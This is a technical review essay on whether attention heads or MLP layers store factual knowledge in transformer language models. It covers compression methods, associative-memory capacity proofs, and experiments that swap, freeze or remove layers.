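# Compressing attention heads and the survival of factual knowledge in transformers

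## What attention heads compute and how they can be compressed

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Most of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, belong to two kinds of layer that alternate through the network. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, which many papers call feed-forward layers) transform the information at each position separately. A trained model can name the capital of France without being given a text that states it, so its weights must somehow connect France with Paris. Engineers have removed, thinned, merged and narrowed the attention part of many models, mostly to make them cheaper to run, and the smaller models can often still answer such questions. Whether this shows that the MLP layers hold all the facts and attention holds none depends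 on what an attention head computes and what each kind of compression removes from it.

### The residual stream and a single head

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector. In Llama 3 8B (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta, 2024), the vector has 4,096 entries. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the prediction comes from those scores. Because layers only add to the stream, an experimenter can set the output of any one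 part to zero and still run the rest of the model, with later layers receiving a stream that lacks that part's contribution.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with four matrices. Write $x_i$ for the stream at position $i$, as a row vector of length $d$. The head forms a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$, a key $k_i = x_i W_K$ and a value $v_i = x_i W_V$, each with $d_h$ entries (128 in Llama 3 8B). It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at the positions it may read, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, averages the values with those weights, and maps the average back to the width of the stream:

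$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i k_j^\top / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{l \in S_i} \exp\left(q_i k_l^\top / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}, \qquad \mathrm{head}(x)_i = \Big(\sum_{j \in S_i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O .$$

$S_i$ is the set of positions that position $i$ can read from, which in a model that generates text from left to right are $i$ and all earlier positions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ keeps the scale of the dot products from growing with $d_h$, since the dot product of two random vectors with $d_h$ entries of variance one has variance $d_h$. Serret (2026), in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*, compares attention to a database lookup. A database returns the one value whose key equals the query, whereas a head returns an average of all the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query.

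Textbooks usually describe the last step as gluing the heads' results together and multiplying by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals giving each head its own block of that matrix and summing the results, which is why it makes sense to speak of removing one head. They also regroup the four matrices into two products:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O .$$

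The first is the head's QK circuit, which is used only in the comparison $x_i W_{QK} x_j^\top$ and so determines which positions the head attends to. (Llama 3 and many other models insert a rotation between $W_Q$ and $W_K$ that depends on the two positions, which complicates the product but doesn't change its role.) The second is the OV circuit, which determines what the head takes from those positions. Position $j$ contributes $a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$. Both products are $d \times d$ matrices, but their rank is at most $d_h$, so a head in Llama 3 8B is limited to 128 dimensions out of 4,096.

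The two circuits can be analyzed separately. Elhage and colleagues propose running a model twice, recording every head's attention weights on the first pass and holding them fixed on the second. In a model made only of attention layers, the output of the second pass is a linear function of the input tokens. The OV circuit therefore applies a fixed linear map to the content a head attends to, producing the head's output.

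### The MLP layer and the size of each part

The MLP layer that follows has no access to other positions. In current models it usually takes a gated form, which Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, write as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \big( (x W_{\mathrm{up}}) \odot \sigma(x W_{\mathrm{gate}}) \big) W_{\mathrm{down}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\sigma$ is a smooth nonlinear function. The intermediate vector is wider than the stream, with 14,336 entries in Llama 3 8B. Each entry responds to some pattern in the stream and, in proportion to its response, adds its own row of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$. That resembles a memory in which a matching key calls up a stored value, and many researchers read MLP layers that way. On this reading an MLP could turn "France" into "Paris", but only at a position where the stream already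 carries France. In a question that ends a few words after the country's name, some attention head has to bring either the country or the finished answer to the end.

Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, each shared by four query heads. The weights of one layer are divided as follows.

| Matrix | Shape | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$, all 32 heads | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
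| $W_K$, 8 shared sets | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4.2 million |
| $W_V$, 8 shared sets | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4.2 million |
| $W_O$, all 32 heads | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| **Attention in total** | | **41.9 million** |
| **MLP** ($W_{\mathrm{up}}$, $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$, $W_{\mathrm{down}}$) | three of 4,096 × 14,336 | **176.2 million** |

Attention thus holds about 19% of the layer's weights. This shape is common. For example, the 8B model in *Ministral 3* (2026), a family from the French company Mistral, has the same widths and head counts. Older designs gave attention a larger share. Elhage and colleagues put the MLP share of a standard transformer at two thirds, which leaves a third for attention. Without shared keys and values, the layer in the table would have 67 million attention weights, or 28% of the total. The matrices that belong to a single query head hold about one million weights, less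 than half a percent of the layer. Deleting all the attention in the layer removes as many weights as deleting 24% of the MLP.

### Four operations that go by the name of compression

Removal takes out individual heads or whole attention layers, including all their heads. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, multiply each head's output by a gate $b$ that is either 0 or 1. A head with $b = 0$ contributes nothing, which disables both its circuits. To make the model smaller as well, Xu and colleagues delete the head's block of $W_O$ and then the parts of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ that fed it. If four query heads share keys and values, deleting one removes only its parts of $W_Q$ and $W_O$, because the other three still use the shared parts of $W_K$ and $W_V$. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) reports finding no existing head-pruning method that applies to models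 with shared keys and values, although setting a head's output to zero works in any model.

The damage from removing several heads together can differ from the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Xu and colleagues expand the error in a layer's output into one term for each removed unit and one for each pair. A pair's term is positive when the two contributions point the same way and negative when they partly cancel, so anyone who ranks heads one at a time can misjudge the damage from removing a set.

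Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero in any of a head's four matrices but leaves the head in place. Zeros in $W_Q$ or $W_K$ disrupt where the head attends, while zeros in $W_V$ or $W_O$ disrupt what it outputs. The head keeps its full width and can still attend to the same positions, but its circuits are sparser.

Reshaping changes the number, width, rank or sharing of heads. The most common form is the sharing just described, called grouped-query attention. It merges $W_K$ and $W_V$ across a group but leaves each head its own $W_Q$ and $W_O$. Each head therefore still has its own QK and OV circuits, though the circuits in a group share a factor. Narrowing a head shrinks all four matrices and lowers the maximum rank of both circuits. Latent attention, which DeepSeek developed, builds the keys and values of all heads from one compact vector per token. Serret gives the size of this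 vector in DeepSeek V2 as 512 entries for 128 heads.

Model designers usually reshape attention heads to shrink the key-value cache rather than to reduce the number of weights. The cache holds the keys and values of every earlier token while the model generates text, so it grows with the text. Llama 3 8B stores 65,536 numbers per token across its 32 layers, and would store four times as many if its heads did not share keys and values. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a survey of such designs, call this store contextual memory and explicitly exclude the trained weights from the term. In the literature on efficient attention, "memory" therefore mostly refers to the text the model has just read, rather than to what it learned in training.

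A sparse attention pattern shrinks $S_i$, the set of positions a head may read, without changing any of the four matrices. Some patterns allow only nearby tokens, and others select a few blocks of text for each query. Any association stored in $W_{OV}$ remains intact, but the head may no longer be able to read the token that the association applies to. Short questions may avoid this problem, since a head limited to the latest 512 positions can still read all of a twenty-token question.

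### Facts, and three ways of testing for them

In these experiments, a fact consists of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as (France, capital, Paris). A relation is then a list of subject and answer pairs. Much of what people call knowledge does not fit this form, but the definition lets an experimenter count the facts a model has lost.

In closed-book free recall, the model must answer in its own words, with no supporting text in the prompt. A multiple-choice test also gives no supporting text, but it lists the right answer among the options, so the model only has to recognise it, and guessing among four options scores 25% on average. Compression can lower the two kinds of score by different amounts. Mistral derived its *Ministral 3* models from a parent with 24 billion parameters by cutting layers, narrowing the residual stream and the MLPs, and retraining the smaller models to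 imitate the parent. From the parent to the 3B model, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 81.0 to 70.7. The score on TriviaQA, which asks trivia questions without options, fell from 79.3 to 59.2. After correcting for guessing, the 3B model lost about 18% of the parent's score on MMLU and 25% on TriviaQA. Because the method did not target attention specifically, these results show how the tests differ but provide little evidence about heads.

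Verbatim memorisation is a stricter test. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro count a passage as memorised if a model, given the first $k$ tokens and always picking the most likely next token, reproduces the next $k$ exactly. They set $k$ to 16, 32 or 50. A single wrong token disqualifies the passage, even if the continuation states the same facts in other words. A model can also recite a sentence about Paris and still fail to answer a question about it, so applying a result on recitation to factual knowledge requires further evidence.

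### Routing and storage

Elhage and colleagues write that "the fundamental action of attention heads is moving information." *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a philosophical study of what language models compute, likewise describes heads as routing information between positions and MLP layers as processing and enriching what arrives. Testing this picture requires definitions under which it could prove either true or false.

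Weights *store* a fact if they contain the association between its subject and its answer. Replacing them with weights that learned different facts, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, should remove the old answer. Weights *route* a fact if they carry the subject, or an answer formed elsewhere, to the place where the model uses it. Replacement weights that learned the same kind of routing on different facts should work nearly as well as the originals.

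Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, ran a swap of this sort. They trained small transformers, with one attention layer and a three-layer MLP, on random strings of 100 bits, and then for an equal time on new strings, by which point the models had lost the old ones. When they put the old MLP weights back beside the new attention weights, with no further training, accuracy on the old strings rose above chance. The MLP therefore held at least part of the old strings, and it could still work with attention weights that had since adapted to other strings. But accuracy above chance is well short of full recovery. The attention weights may also have held some string-specific content, or the two parts may have been mismatched because they came from different stages of training. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes MLPs built to hold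 a chosen set of facts, which an experimenter can swap to change a transformer's answers. With up to 10% of the facts edited, the method scored above 0.99 on a measure of successful editing.

Deletion is a less precise test than a swap. Nguyen and colleagues also trained models whose attention weights stayed at zero throughout, and those models failed to learn the strings. A component that only routes information can therefore be essential, so if deleting a head makes a model lose a fact, that does not by itself show that the head stored it.

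The definitions are hardest to apply to a head that both moves information between positions and stores facts. Suppose that, at the end of "The capital of France is", a head's QK circuit directs it to "France", and its OV circuit turns the vector for France into one that raises the score of "Paris". The head moves information from one position to another, but its weights also contain the pairing of country and capital. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, looked for such heads without running the model. They multiplied each head's OV matrix by the embedding matrix $E$ and the unembedding matrix $U$ to get a table $E\,W_{OV}\,U$ with a score for every pair of tokens, then checked how often a country's row ranked its capital near the top. In Pythia 12B, an open research model, setting the highest-scoring heads to zero reduced accuracy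 on capitals from 0.97 to 0.00 but barely changed accuracy on control tasks with other relations. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, left accuracy on capitals at 0.95.

A head that promotes "Paris" when it reads the position of "France" may only be moving information, if earlier layers have already written the capital there. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found a similar case, in which the heads that fetched the capital from the country's position depended heavily on what early MLP layers had written there. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tested this more directly in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They fed a head's OV matrix the bare embedding of a country, which no earlier layer had changed.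 One head in the tenth layer still produced some capitals. A head in the next layer, which also attends to the country and promotes the right answer, produced none and seems to pass the country's name along. A later MLP also moves the residual stream from the country towards the capital, so the tenth-layer head is at most one of several places where the association is stored.

A head that maps the bare subject to the answer counts as a store under the definitions above, whatever else it does. But some of the factual information may be in the embeddings. If they place countries and capitals in a regular arrangement, one linear map can take many countries to their capitals without storing each pair separately.

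Models with no MLP layers are a cleaner case. In a one-layer attention-only model, Elhage and colleagues found a head that, when it attends from "K" to an earlier "Israel", raises the score of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", Israel's parliament. They also found that such heads are limited because the QK circuit links the current token to the earlier one and the OV circuit links the earlier one to the output, but nothing in the head links all three. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Similarly, when a head in such a model attends to "France", it promotes the same answers whatever the relation, which can change only how strongly the head promotes them. Capacity proofs address how much attention weights can store despite such limits.

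### The inference at issue

The argument from compression to the role of attention has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If attention weights stored a model's facts, compressing those weights would destroy many of the facts.
2. Compressing attention leaves the facts largely intact.
3. So attention weights do not store them.

The argument is valid, so any weakness lies in its premises. Premise 1 concerns the weights that would store facts, mainly $W_V$ and $W_O$. A sparse attention pattern cannot test this premise because it leaves every weight in place. Premise 2 requires a measure of factual knowledge, but multiple-choice questions, free answers and recited passages may give different results for the same compressed model. The argument is open to doubt because several heads may hold the same fact, attention has far fewer weights to remove than the MLPs, a test may measure something other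 than recall, and retraining may restore facts lost in compression.

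## What proofs say attention weights can store

Mathematicians can determine, without training a model, whether attention weights could hold facts at all. They choose a set of facts, write the weights by hand, and prove that a transformer with those weights correctly answers every question about those facts. Most of these proofs use the linear associative memory, a matrix that returns a stored vector when multiplied by the matching key. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, trace the idea to work by Teuvo Kohonen and others in 1972.

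### A matrix as a memory

To store pairs of a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, both row vectors, add up their outer products. Multiplying by a key then gives

$$M = \sum_i k_i^\top v_i, \qquad k_j M = (k_j k_j^\top)\, v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_j k_i^\top)\, v_i .$$

If the keys have length one and are orthogonal, the second sum is zero and the result is exactly $v_j$.

Take the keys France (1, 0, 0), Japan (0, 1, 0) and Kenya (0, 0, 1), and the values Paris (0, 1, 0), Tokyo (0, 0, 1) and Nairobi (1, 0, 0). The memory is

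$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying France's key by it picks out the top row, which is Paris. Three dimensions have no room for a fourth orthogonal key. In general, as *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) notes, a matrix that takes keys with $N$ entries can store up to $N$ pairs this way.

Now add Peru, with the key (0.6, 0.8, 0), and Lima, with the value (0.8, 0, 0.6). Peru's key has a dot product of 0.6 with France's, so France now returns Paris plus 0.6 times Lima, or (0.48, 1, 0.36). But a language model doesn't need the exact vector, because it only has to give the right token the highest score. Scoring each capital by its dot product with the output gives:

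| Query | Paris | Tokyo | Nairobi | Lima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | **1.00** | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Japan | 0.00 | **1.48** | 0.64 | 1.40 |
| Kenya | 0.00 | 0.00 | **1.00** | 0.80 |
| Peru | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.80 | **1.48** |

The memory still returns the right capital for all four countries, but for Japan, Tokyo scores only 0.08 higher than Lima. Adding a fifth pair, Chile (0, 0.6, 0.8) and Santiago (0.8, 0.6, 0), raises Lima's score for Japan by 0.38 and leaves Tokyo's unchanged, so the memory now returns Lima for Japan.

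In thousands of dimensions, random vectors are nearly orthogonal, so interference builds up much more slowly. For random keys and values, Barnfield and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large $d$, some $d \times d$ matrix retrieves all $n$ pairs if $d^2$ exceeds $2n \log n$ (natural logarithm), and none does if $d^2$ is smaller. Roughly, if the right answer scores 1, each wrong answer has a random score with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/d$, and the largest of $n$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ times that. The threshold is where this largest wrong score reaches 1. For $d$ = 4,096, the width of Llama 3 8B, the formula gives about 630,000 pairs, or 27 weights per pair. The plain sum of outer products is not the most efficient matrix, and the proof that it works requires $d^2$ above $8n \log n$.

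The keys in these proofs are fixed vectors for tokens such as "France", not the vectors $x_j W_K$ that a head computes from the text. The term "associative memory" can be confusing because *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) also uses it for the key-value cache, which a model discards when it finishes a text.

### An OV circuit as a memory, and the cost of a narrow head

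When a head attends to a single position $j$, its output is $x_j W_{OV}$. If $x_j$ is the embedding of a subject and $W_{OV}$ is a sum of outer products of subject embeddings and answer vectors, the head looks up the answer as it moves information. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes transformer weight matrices in general as weighted sums of outer products, and shows that gradient descent on pairs of tokens produces such sums.

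The head's width $d_h$ limits the rank of $W_{OV}$. In the example with three countries, a head of width 2 could keep the first two coordinates of each key, but it would then return nothing for Kenya. If it instead projected the keys onto the plane perpendicular to (1, 1, 1), the right capital would score 2/3 for every country and the wrong ones would score −1/3. A memory can therefore lose rank without losing a proportional share of its pairs.

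*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) calculates this effect for large matrices. With $p$ pairs, the critical value of $p \log p / d^2$ is 0.50 at full rank, 0.46 at half rank and 0.31 at a quarter. Halving the rank of a full-rank matrix therefore reduces its capacity by about 8% on this measure. The paper proves the reduced-rank values for a simplified problem in which each key has its own set of wrong answers, and shows that the original problem allows at least as many pairs. But a head in Llama 3 8B has at most one thirty-second of full rank, which leaves much less room to cut rank without losing capacity. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) gives a construction that, up to logarithmic factors, stores about $d_h d$ pairs at rank $d_h$, a number proportional to the head's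 width.

### Storing facts in attention or in an MLP

A fact has a relation as well as a subject, and the relevant words may be anywhere in the prompt. Nichani and colleagues therefore define a recall task with $S$ subjects, $R$ relations and one answer for each of the $SR$ subject-relation pairs. Each prompt contains one subject and one relation at random positions among noise tokens, followed by an end token. The model must then give the answer. No two relations share an answer, and $D$ is the largest number of different answers to any one relation. Every token has a fixed random embedding, so the embeddings contain no information about the facts.

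The model has a single attention layer with $H$ heads of width $d_h$, followed by an MLP of width $m$. This gives $4Hdd_h$ attention weights and $2md$ MLP weights. Nichani and colleagues prove that even without the MLP, some choice of weights answers every prompt correctly if, up to logarithmic factors,

$$d \ge \max(R, D) \quad \text{and} \quad H d_h \ge S + R .$$

When $D \le R \le S$, the number of attention weights in a model that just meets these conditions is roughly proportional to the number of facts.

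The construction assigns each head a group of up to about $d_h$ subjects or relations. The QK circuit makes the end token attend to any member of the group that appears in the prompt. If none does, the end token attends to itself and the head writes nothing. The OV circuit is an associative memory that maps a subject to the sum of all its answers, one per relation, and a relation to the sum of all the answers it ever takes. If the prompt contains "France" and "capital", the head for France promotes Paris, French and the euro, while the head for capitals promotes Paris, Tokyo and Nairobi. Only Paris is on both lists. Interference adds noise to the scores, but in the proof each head gives every answer on its list between 4/5 and 6/5, and any other token at most 1/5. Adding the two heads' scores gives Paris at least 8/5 and every other token at most 7/5.

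This construction avoids the limit Elhage and colleagues described, that a single head cannot connect a subject, a relation and an answer. Two heads each hold part of the connection, and adding their outputs completes it. The method depends on relations having separate answers. "Place of birth" and "place of death" share answers, so for someone born in London who died in Paris, both cities would be on both lists and neither would clearly score higher. The method can also require many weights. If every subject has its own answer to a relation, as with countries and capitals, then $D$ equals $S$, and the construction needs on the order of $S^2$ attention weights however few relations there are.

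In a second construction, the attention heads only copy the subject and relation embeddings to the end token, where the MLP maps their sum to the answer. The number of MLP weights, $md$, must grow in proportion to $SR$, again up to logarithmic factors, and $m$ must be at least the number of facts that share the most common answer. The embedding dimension $d$ can be far smaller than in the attention-only model, but the condition $Hd_h \ge S + R$ remains because the heads still have to pick out subjects and relations from the noise.

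Removing the heads that respond to "France" makes either model fail every question about France. Swapping in the attention weights from a model with a different table of facts would distinguish the two. In the MLP construction, the swap would leave the answers unchanged, because the attention weights depend on which tokens are subjects and relations but not on the answers. In the attention-only construction, the attention weights contain the answers, so the swap would replace the old facts with new ones. The first premise of the argument from compression, that damaging a store destroys facts, holds for the attention-only model, but an experimenter could not tell from a loss of facts after pruning which model they had.

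The logarithmic factors are too large for the theorem to give a usable model size. In the formal version, the conditions on $d$ and $Hd_h$ each include the sixth power of a logarithm, which exceeds 600,000 for a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. The theorem therefore shows how the required size grows, while the evidence on actual sizes comes from training. Nichani and colleagues trained small models of many shapes and found the largest table each could answer with at least 99% accuracy. The number of facts in that table grew linearly with the total number of weights. With a fixed table of 1,024 facts, they could shrink the MLP and enlarge the attention layer, or do the reverse, and accuracy stayed near 100% until the attention layer became too small. They also proved that any model that answers a random table perfectly needs at least about $SR \log D$ bits, so no design could greatly improve on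 the growth rate.

### Capacity and the number of heads

Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, study a different kind of memory. Each of their examples consists of $n$ context vectors, a query vector and an arbitrary label, and the layer memorises the examples if it outputs every label correctly. They prove that one attention layer can memorise at least

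$$H\,(\min(n, d_h) - 1) + 1$$

examples. For 32 heads of width 128, this gives 4,065 examples when the contexts have 128 vectors or more, but only 609 when they have 20. Widening the heads beyond $n$ does not improve the bound, whereas doubling their number nearly doubles it.

The theorem assumes that $n$ is smaller than $d$, that the context vectors of each example are linearly independent, and that any $n$ of the query vectors are linearly independent. The condition on queries fails if every prompt ends in the same token and no earlier layer has acted on it. Mahdavi and colleagues tested the assumptions on 2,000 photographs in a vision transformer, where the vector at the position that produces the answer is also initially the same for every image. The condition on queries failed at the input but held after one attention layer, even with random weights. They consider linear independence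 a better fit for continuous data such as images than for language.

The proof adds heads one at a time. Each new head handles $\min(n, d_h) - 1$ new examples, and its QK circuit is set so that its softmax puts nearly all its weight on one position in every earlier example. This fixes the head's contribution on those examples, so it cannot disturb what the layer has already memorised. Once the attention patterns are in place, solving linear equations gives the value and output weights that produce the labels. In experiments with random data, the fraction of examples that trained layers memorised also rose almost linearly with the number of heads before levelling off.

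Under these assumptions, an attention layer can memorise at least as many examples as a two-layer MLP of comparable size, up to constant factors. But an example here is a whole input, so a reworded question counts as a new example. Mahdavi and colleagues distinguish this definition from associative memory. The formula is only a lower bound. Removing half the heads halves the number of examples the theorem guarantees, but a real layer may have had more capacity than it needed.

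### Facts held in the embeddings

Nichani and colleagues fix the embeddings at random, but real models train them. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, show that trained embeddings can hold the facts themselves. In their task, the answers for all $N$ subjects and $R$ relations come from one shared set, so the method of intersecting two lists would fail.

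The construction gives each answer a code of $6 \log_2 N$ entries, each +1 or −1, and builds a subject's embedding by stacking the codes of its $R$ answers. If the relations are capital, language and currency, France's embedding is the code for Paris, followed by the codes for French and the euro. The attention layer combines the subject with a number that identifies the relation. The MLP then takes both the embedding and its negative, subtracts at least 2 from every entry outside that relation's block, and sets negative results to zero. Since the entries are at most 1, this erases the other blocks and leaves the answer's code.

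The MLP in this model is a selector that contains no facts, and its width grows only with $R \log N$. An alternative version has no MLP and uses one head per relation. Each head's QK circuit checks for its relation, and its OV circuit copies the corresponding block. Those OV weights would be the same for any table of facts, so by the swap test the heads route the answers and the embeddings store them. The embedding table still needs about $6NR \log_2 N$ weights, and Ravfogel and colleagues note that the total number of weights is similar to that of earlier constructions.

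Trained models behaved much as the construction predicts. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, models with trainable embeddings memorised all the facts at an embedding dimension of 128, whereas models with frozen random embeddings needed 512. Ravfogel and colleagues then generated new random facts and computed subject embeddings to encode them, leaving the trained MLP unchanged. The model correctly answered many questions about the new facts without further training. In models trained with frozen embeddings, the same procedure left accuracy near chance.

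The errors made by models that were too small also fit this account. At 48 dimensions, accuracy was 59%, and 84% of the errors were answers to another relation for the same subject, as if the model had given France's currency when asked for its capital. When the embeddings were frozen, such answers made up 39% of errors at similar accuracy.

Evidence from large language models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict answers from the residual stream at the subject's position in five models of up to 14 billion parameters. For facts about people, the average reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 if it always comes first, rose from 0.44 at the embeddings to 0.69 at the best layer, often in the second half of the network. Some of the information was therefore already in the embeddings, but the attention and MLP layers before the best layer seem to have written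 or rearranged much of it. The probes' success also doesn't establish that the model uses this information. Still, embeddings are a third possible store, and head pruning doesn't change them, so a model that keeps its facts after losing heads may hold them in its embeddings rather than in its MLPs.

### Whether training finds these solutions

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The few proofs about training concern simpler models. Nichani and colleagues analysed a single head with orthogonal embeddings and no softmax or MLP. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the head learns every fact. If there are many more subjects than relations, it learns the relations first, and for a while it answers a question about France's capital with a random capital.

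The training algorithm affects this order. In *Muon Learns Facts Better*, Li, Di and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of head and found that under gradient flow, subjects take about $\sqrt{S/R}$ times as long to learn as relations, which was roughly twice as long for 64 subjects and 16 relations. An idealised version of Muon, an optimiser that equalises the strength of an update in all directions, learns both at nearly the same rate. For an idealised version of Adam, another common optimiser, the order depends on the embeddings and can even reverse. The head's capacity is the same in all these cases, but what it would appear to store partway through training depends on the algorithm.

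Training may also need a larger model than storage alone requires. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler task, in which a model must find one marked token in a sequence and recall its label. They analysed training that consists of one small gradient step followed by two large ones. On short sequences, both an attention-only model and one with an MLP reach the best possible capacity, up to logarithmic factors, with close to the minimum number of training examples. On long sequences, they need either more examples or more dimensions than storage requires.

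None of these proofs covers a model in which training could store facts in either the attention weights or the MLP. Nichani and Li analysed attention heads without an MLP, and in Vural's combined model the only trainable weights outside the QK circuit come after the MLP's nonlinearity. When Nichani and colleagues trained full models, with both attention and MLP weights trainable, they measured how many facts each model stored but not which weights stored them.

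## Small transformers trained on chosen facts

To find out where training stores facts, an experimenter can invent facts, train a small transformer only on them, and then swap, freeze or remove one kind of layer. If the facts are random, the model can't infer answers from general patterns, and the experimenter knows how many bits it had to store.

### Old MLP weights beside new attention weights

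Nguyen and colleagues generated 100,000 strings of 100 random bits and trained transformers to predict each bit from the bits before it. They drew the string of rank $k$ with probability proportional to $1/k$, so a few strings came up very often and most came up rarely. They counted a string as memorised once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

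To predict the next bit, a model has to identify the string it is reading. Twenty earlier bits are usually enough, because the average number of other strings that match them, out of 99,999, is only about 0.1. But before attention, the residual stream at each position contains only one bit and the position's number, so the heads have to collect the other bits. In the trained one-layer models, heads specialised in fixed positions and kept attending to them however far into the string the model was.

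Nguyen and colleagues then tested what the heads pass on by running the model on 1,000 strings it had never been trained on. They trained linear classifiers to identify each string from a layer's output. Accuracy from the attention output passed 80% early in training and kept improving, while accuracy from the MLP output levelled off well below 50% and later declined. Because the attention output identifies even unfamiliar strings, the heads must have learned a general way of summarising bits, whatever else their weights contain.

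In the swap described earlier, the one-layer models trained for 40,000 steps on each set of strings. The hybrid combined the final attention weights with the MLP weights saved just before the switch to the new strings. The embeddings can't account for the hybrid's above-chance accuracy on the old strings, because the vocabulary has only two tokens and every string uses both.

Nguyen and colleagues do not report the opposite hybrid, with old attention weights and new MLP weights. If that hybrid also scored above chance on the old strings, the attention weights would be storing part of them too.

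A second experiment gives better evidence that attention weights can help a model memorise strings they were not trained on. Every 50 training steps, Nguyen and colleagues copied the model, froze the copy's attention weights and trained only its MLP on a held-out set of strings. The copies learned these strings more accurately when a linear classifier could more easily identify strings from the attention output. This may also explain why the original models learned their second set of strings faster than their first. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million weights, memorised some of the new strings after seeing them once.

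The models with attention weights held at zero failed to learn the training strings, and their copies barely improved on the held-out strings. The models' MLPs had no information about which bits had appeared at which earlier positions.

Nguyen and colleagues also varied the number of heads and the width of the model, in both one-layer and 12-layer transformers. Within each type, the final loss depended almost entirely on the total number of weights. The number of memorised strings grew in proportion to that total, with the one-layer models storing about 0.5 bits per weight and the 12-layer models about 1 bit. These results don't show which weights stored the strings, because widening a model enlarged both its attention and MLP layers.

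In a separate set of one-layer models, the MLP's width varied independently. Performance was much worse when the MLP was narrower than the residual stream, but making it wider than the stream helped only slightly. This is some evidence against the view that the MLP is the only store, since extra MLP weights should then add capacity. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the MLP is no longer the limiting factor beyond that point. In their account of memorisation, the heads can pass on only a limited amount of information about each string, which would explain why a wider MLP helps so little.

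### Freezing attention or the MLP at random values

Another way to separate the two kinds of layer is to leave one of them untrained. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, compared a standard transformer with three variants:

- In Frozen-QK, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ keep their random starting values. Where a head attends still depends on the text, and training can influence it by changing the residual stream.
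- In MixiT, short for Mixing Transformer, a fixed random matrix replaces the attention weights $a_{ij}$. Each position mixes in earlier positions in the same proportions whatever the text contains.
- In Frozen-MLP, all the MLP weights keep their random starting values, while attention and the embeddings train as usual.

The memorisation test used 262,144 random key-value pairs. Each value was one of 512 numbers, so it carried 9 bits. Two other tests put the answer in the prompt. In the retrieval test, the prompt listed up to 30 random pairs and then repeated one key, and the model had to give its value. In the $k$-hop test, the model had to find the previous occurrence of a token, move to the token that followed it, and repeat this up to 16 times.

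| | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT | Frozen-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs memorised | 100% | 69% | 67% | 19% |
| Trainable weights in the memorisation test | 790,400 | 724,352 | 724,736 | 394,880 |
| Bits stored per trainable weight | 2.98 | 2.25 | 2.18 | 1.13 |
| Retrieval from the prompt | 100% | 97% | 11% | 100% |
| $k$-hop | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% | 99.9% |

MixiT could hardly retrieve anything from the prompt but memorised two thirds of the pairs. Frozen-MLP retrieved perfectly but memorised poorly. A general loss of ability would not produce this pattern, so it is good evidence that attention and MLP layers contribute differently to retrieval and memorisation.

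The freezing experiment is weaker evidence that attention stores nothing. Freezing the MLPs removed half of the trainable weights. Freezing the queries and keys removed only 8%, but the model then failed to learn 31% of the pairs. Relative to the number of weights frozen, the queries and keys mattered more than the MLPs. The loss from freezing may be larger than measured, because the standard model learned every pair and might have had room for more. Dong and colleagues conclude that MLPs are largely responsible for memorisation but that trained attention adds to it.

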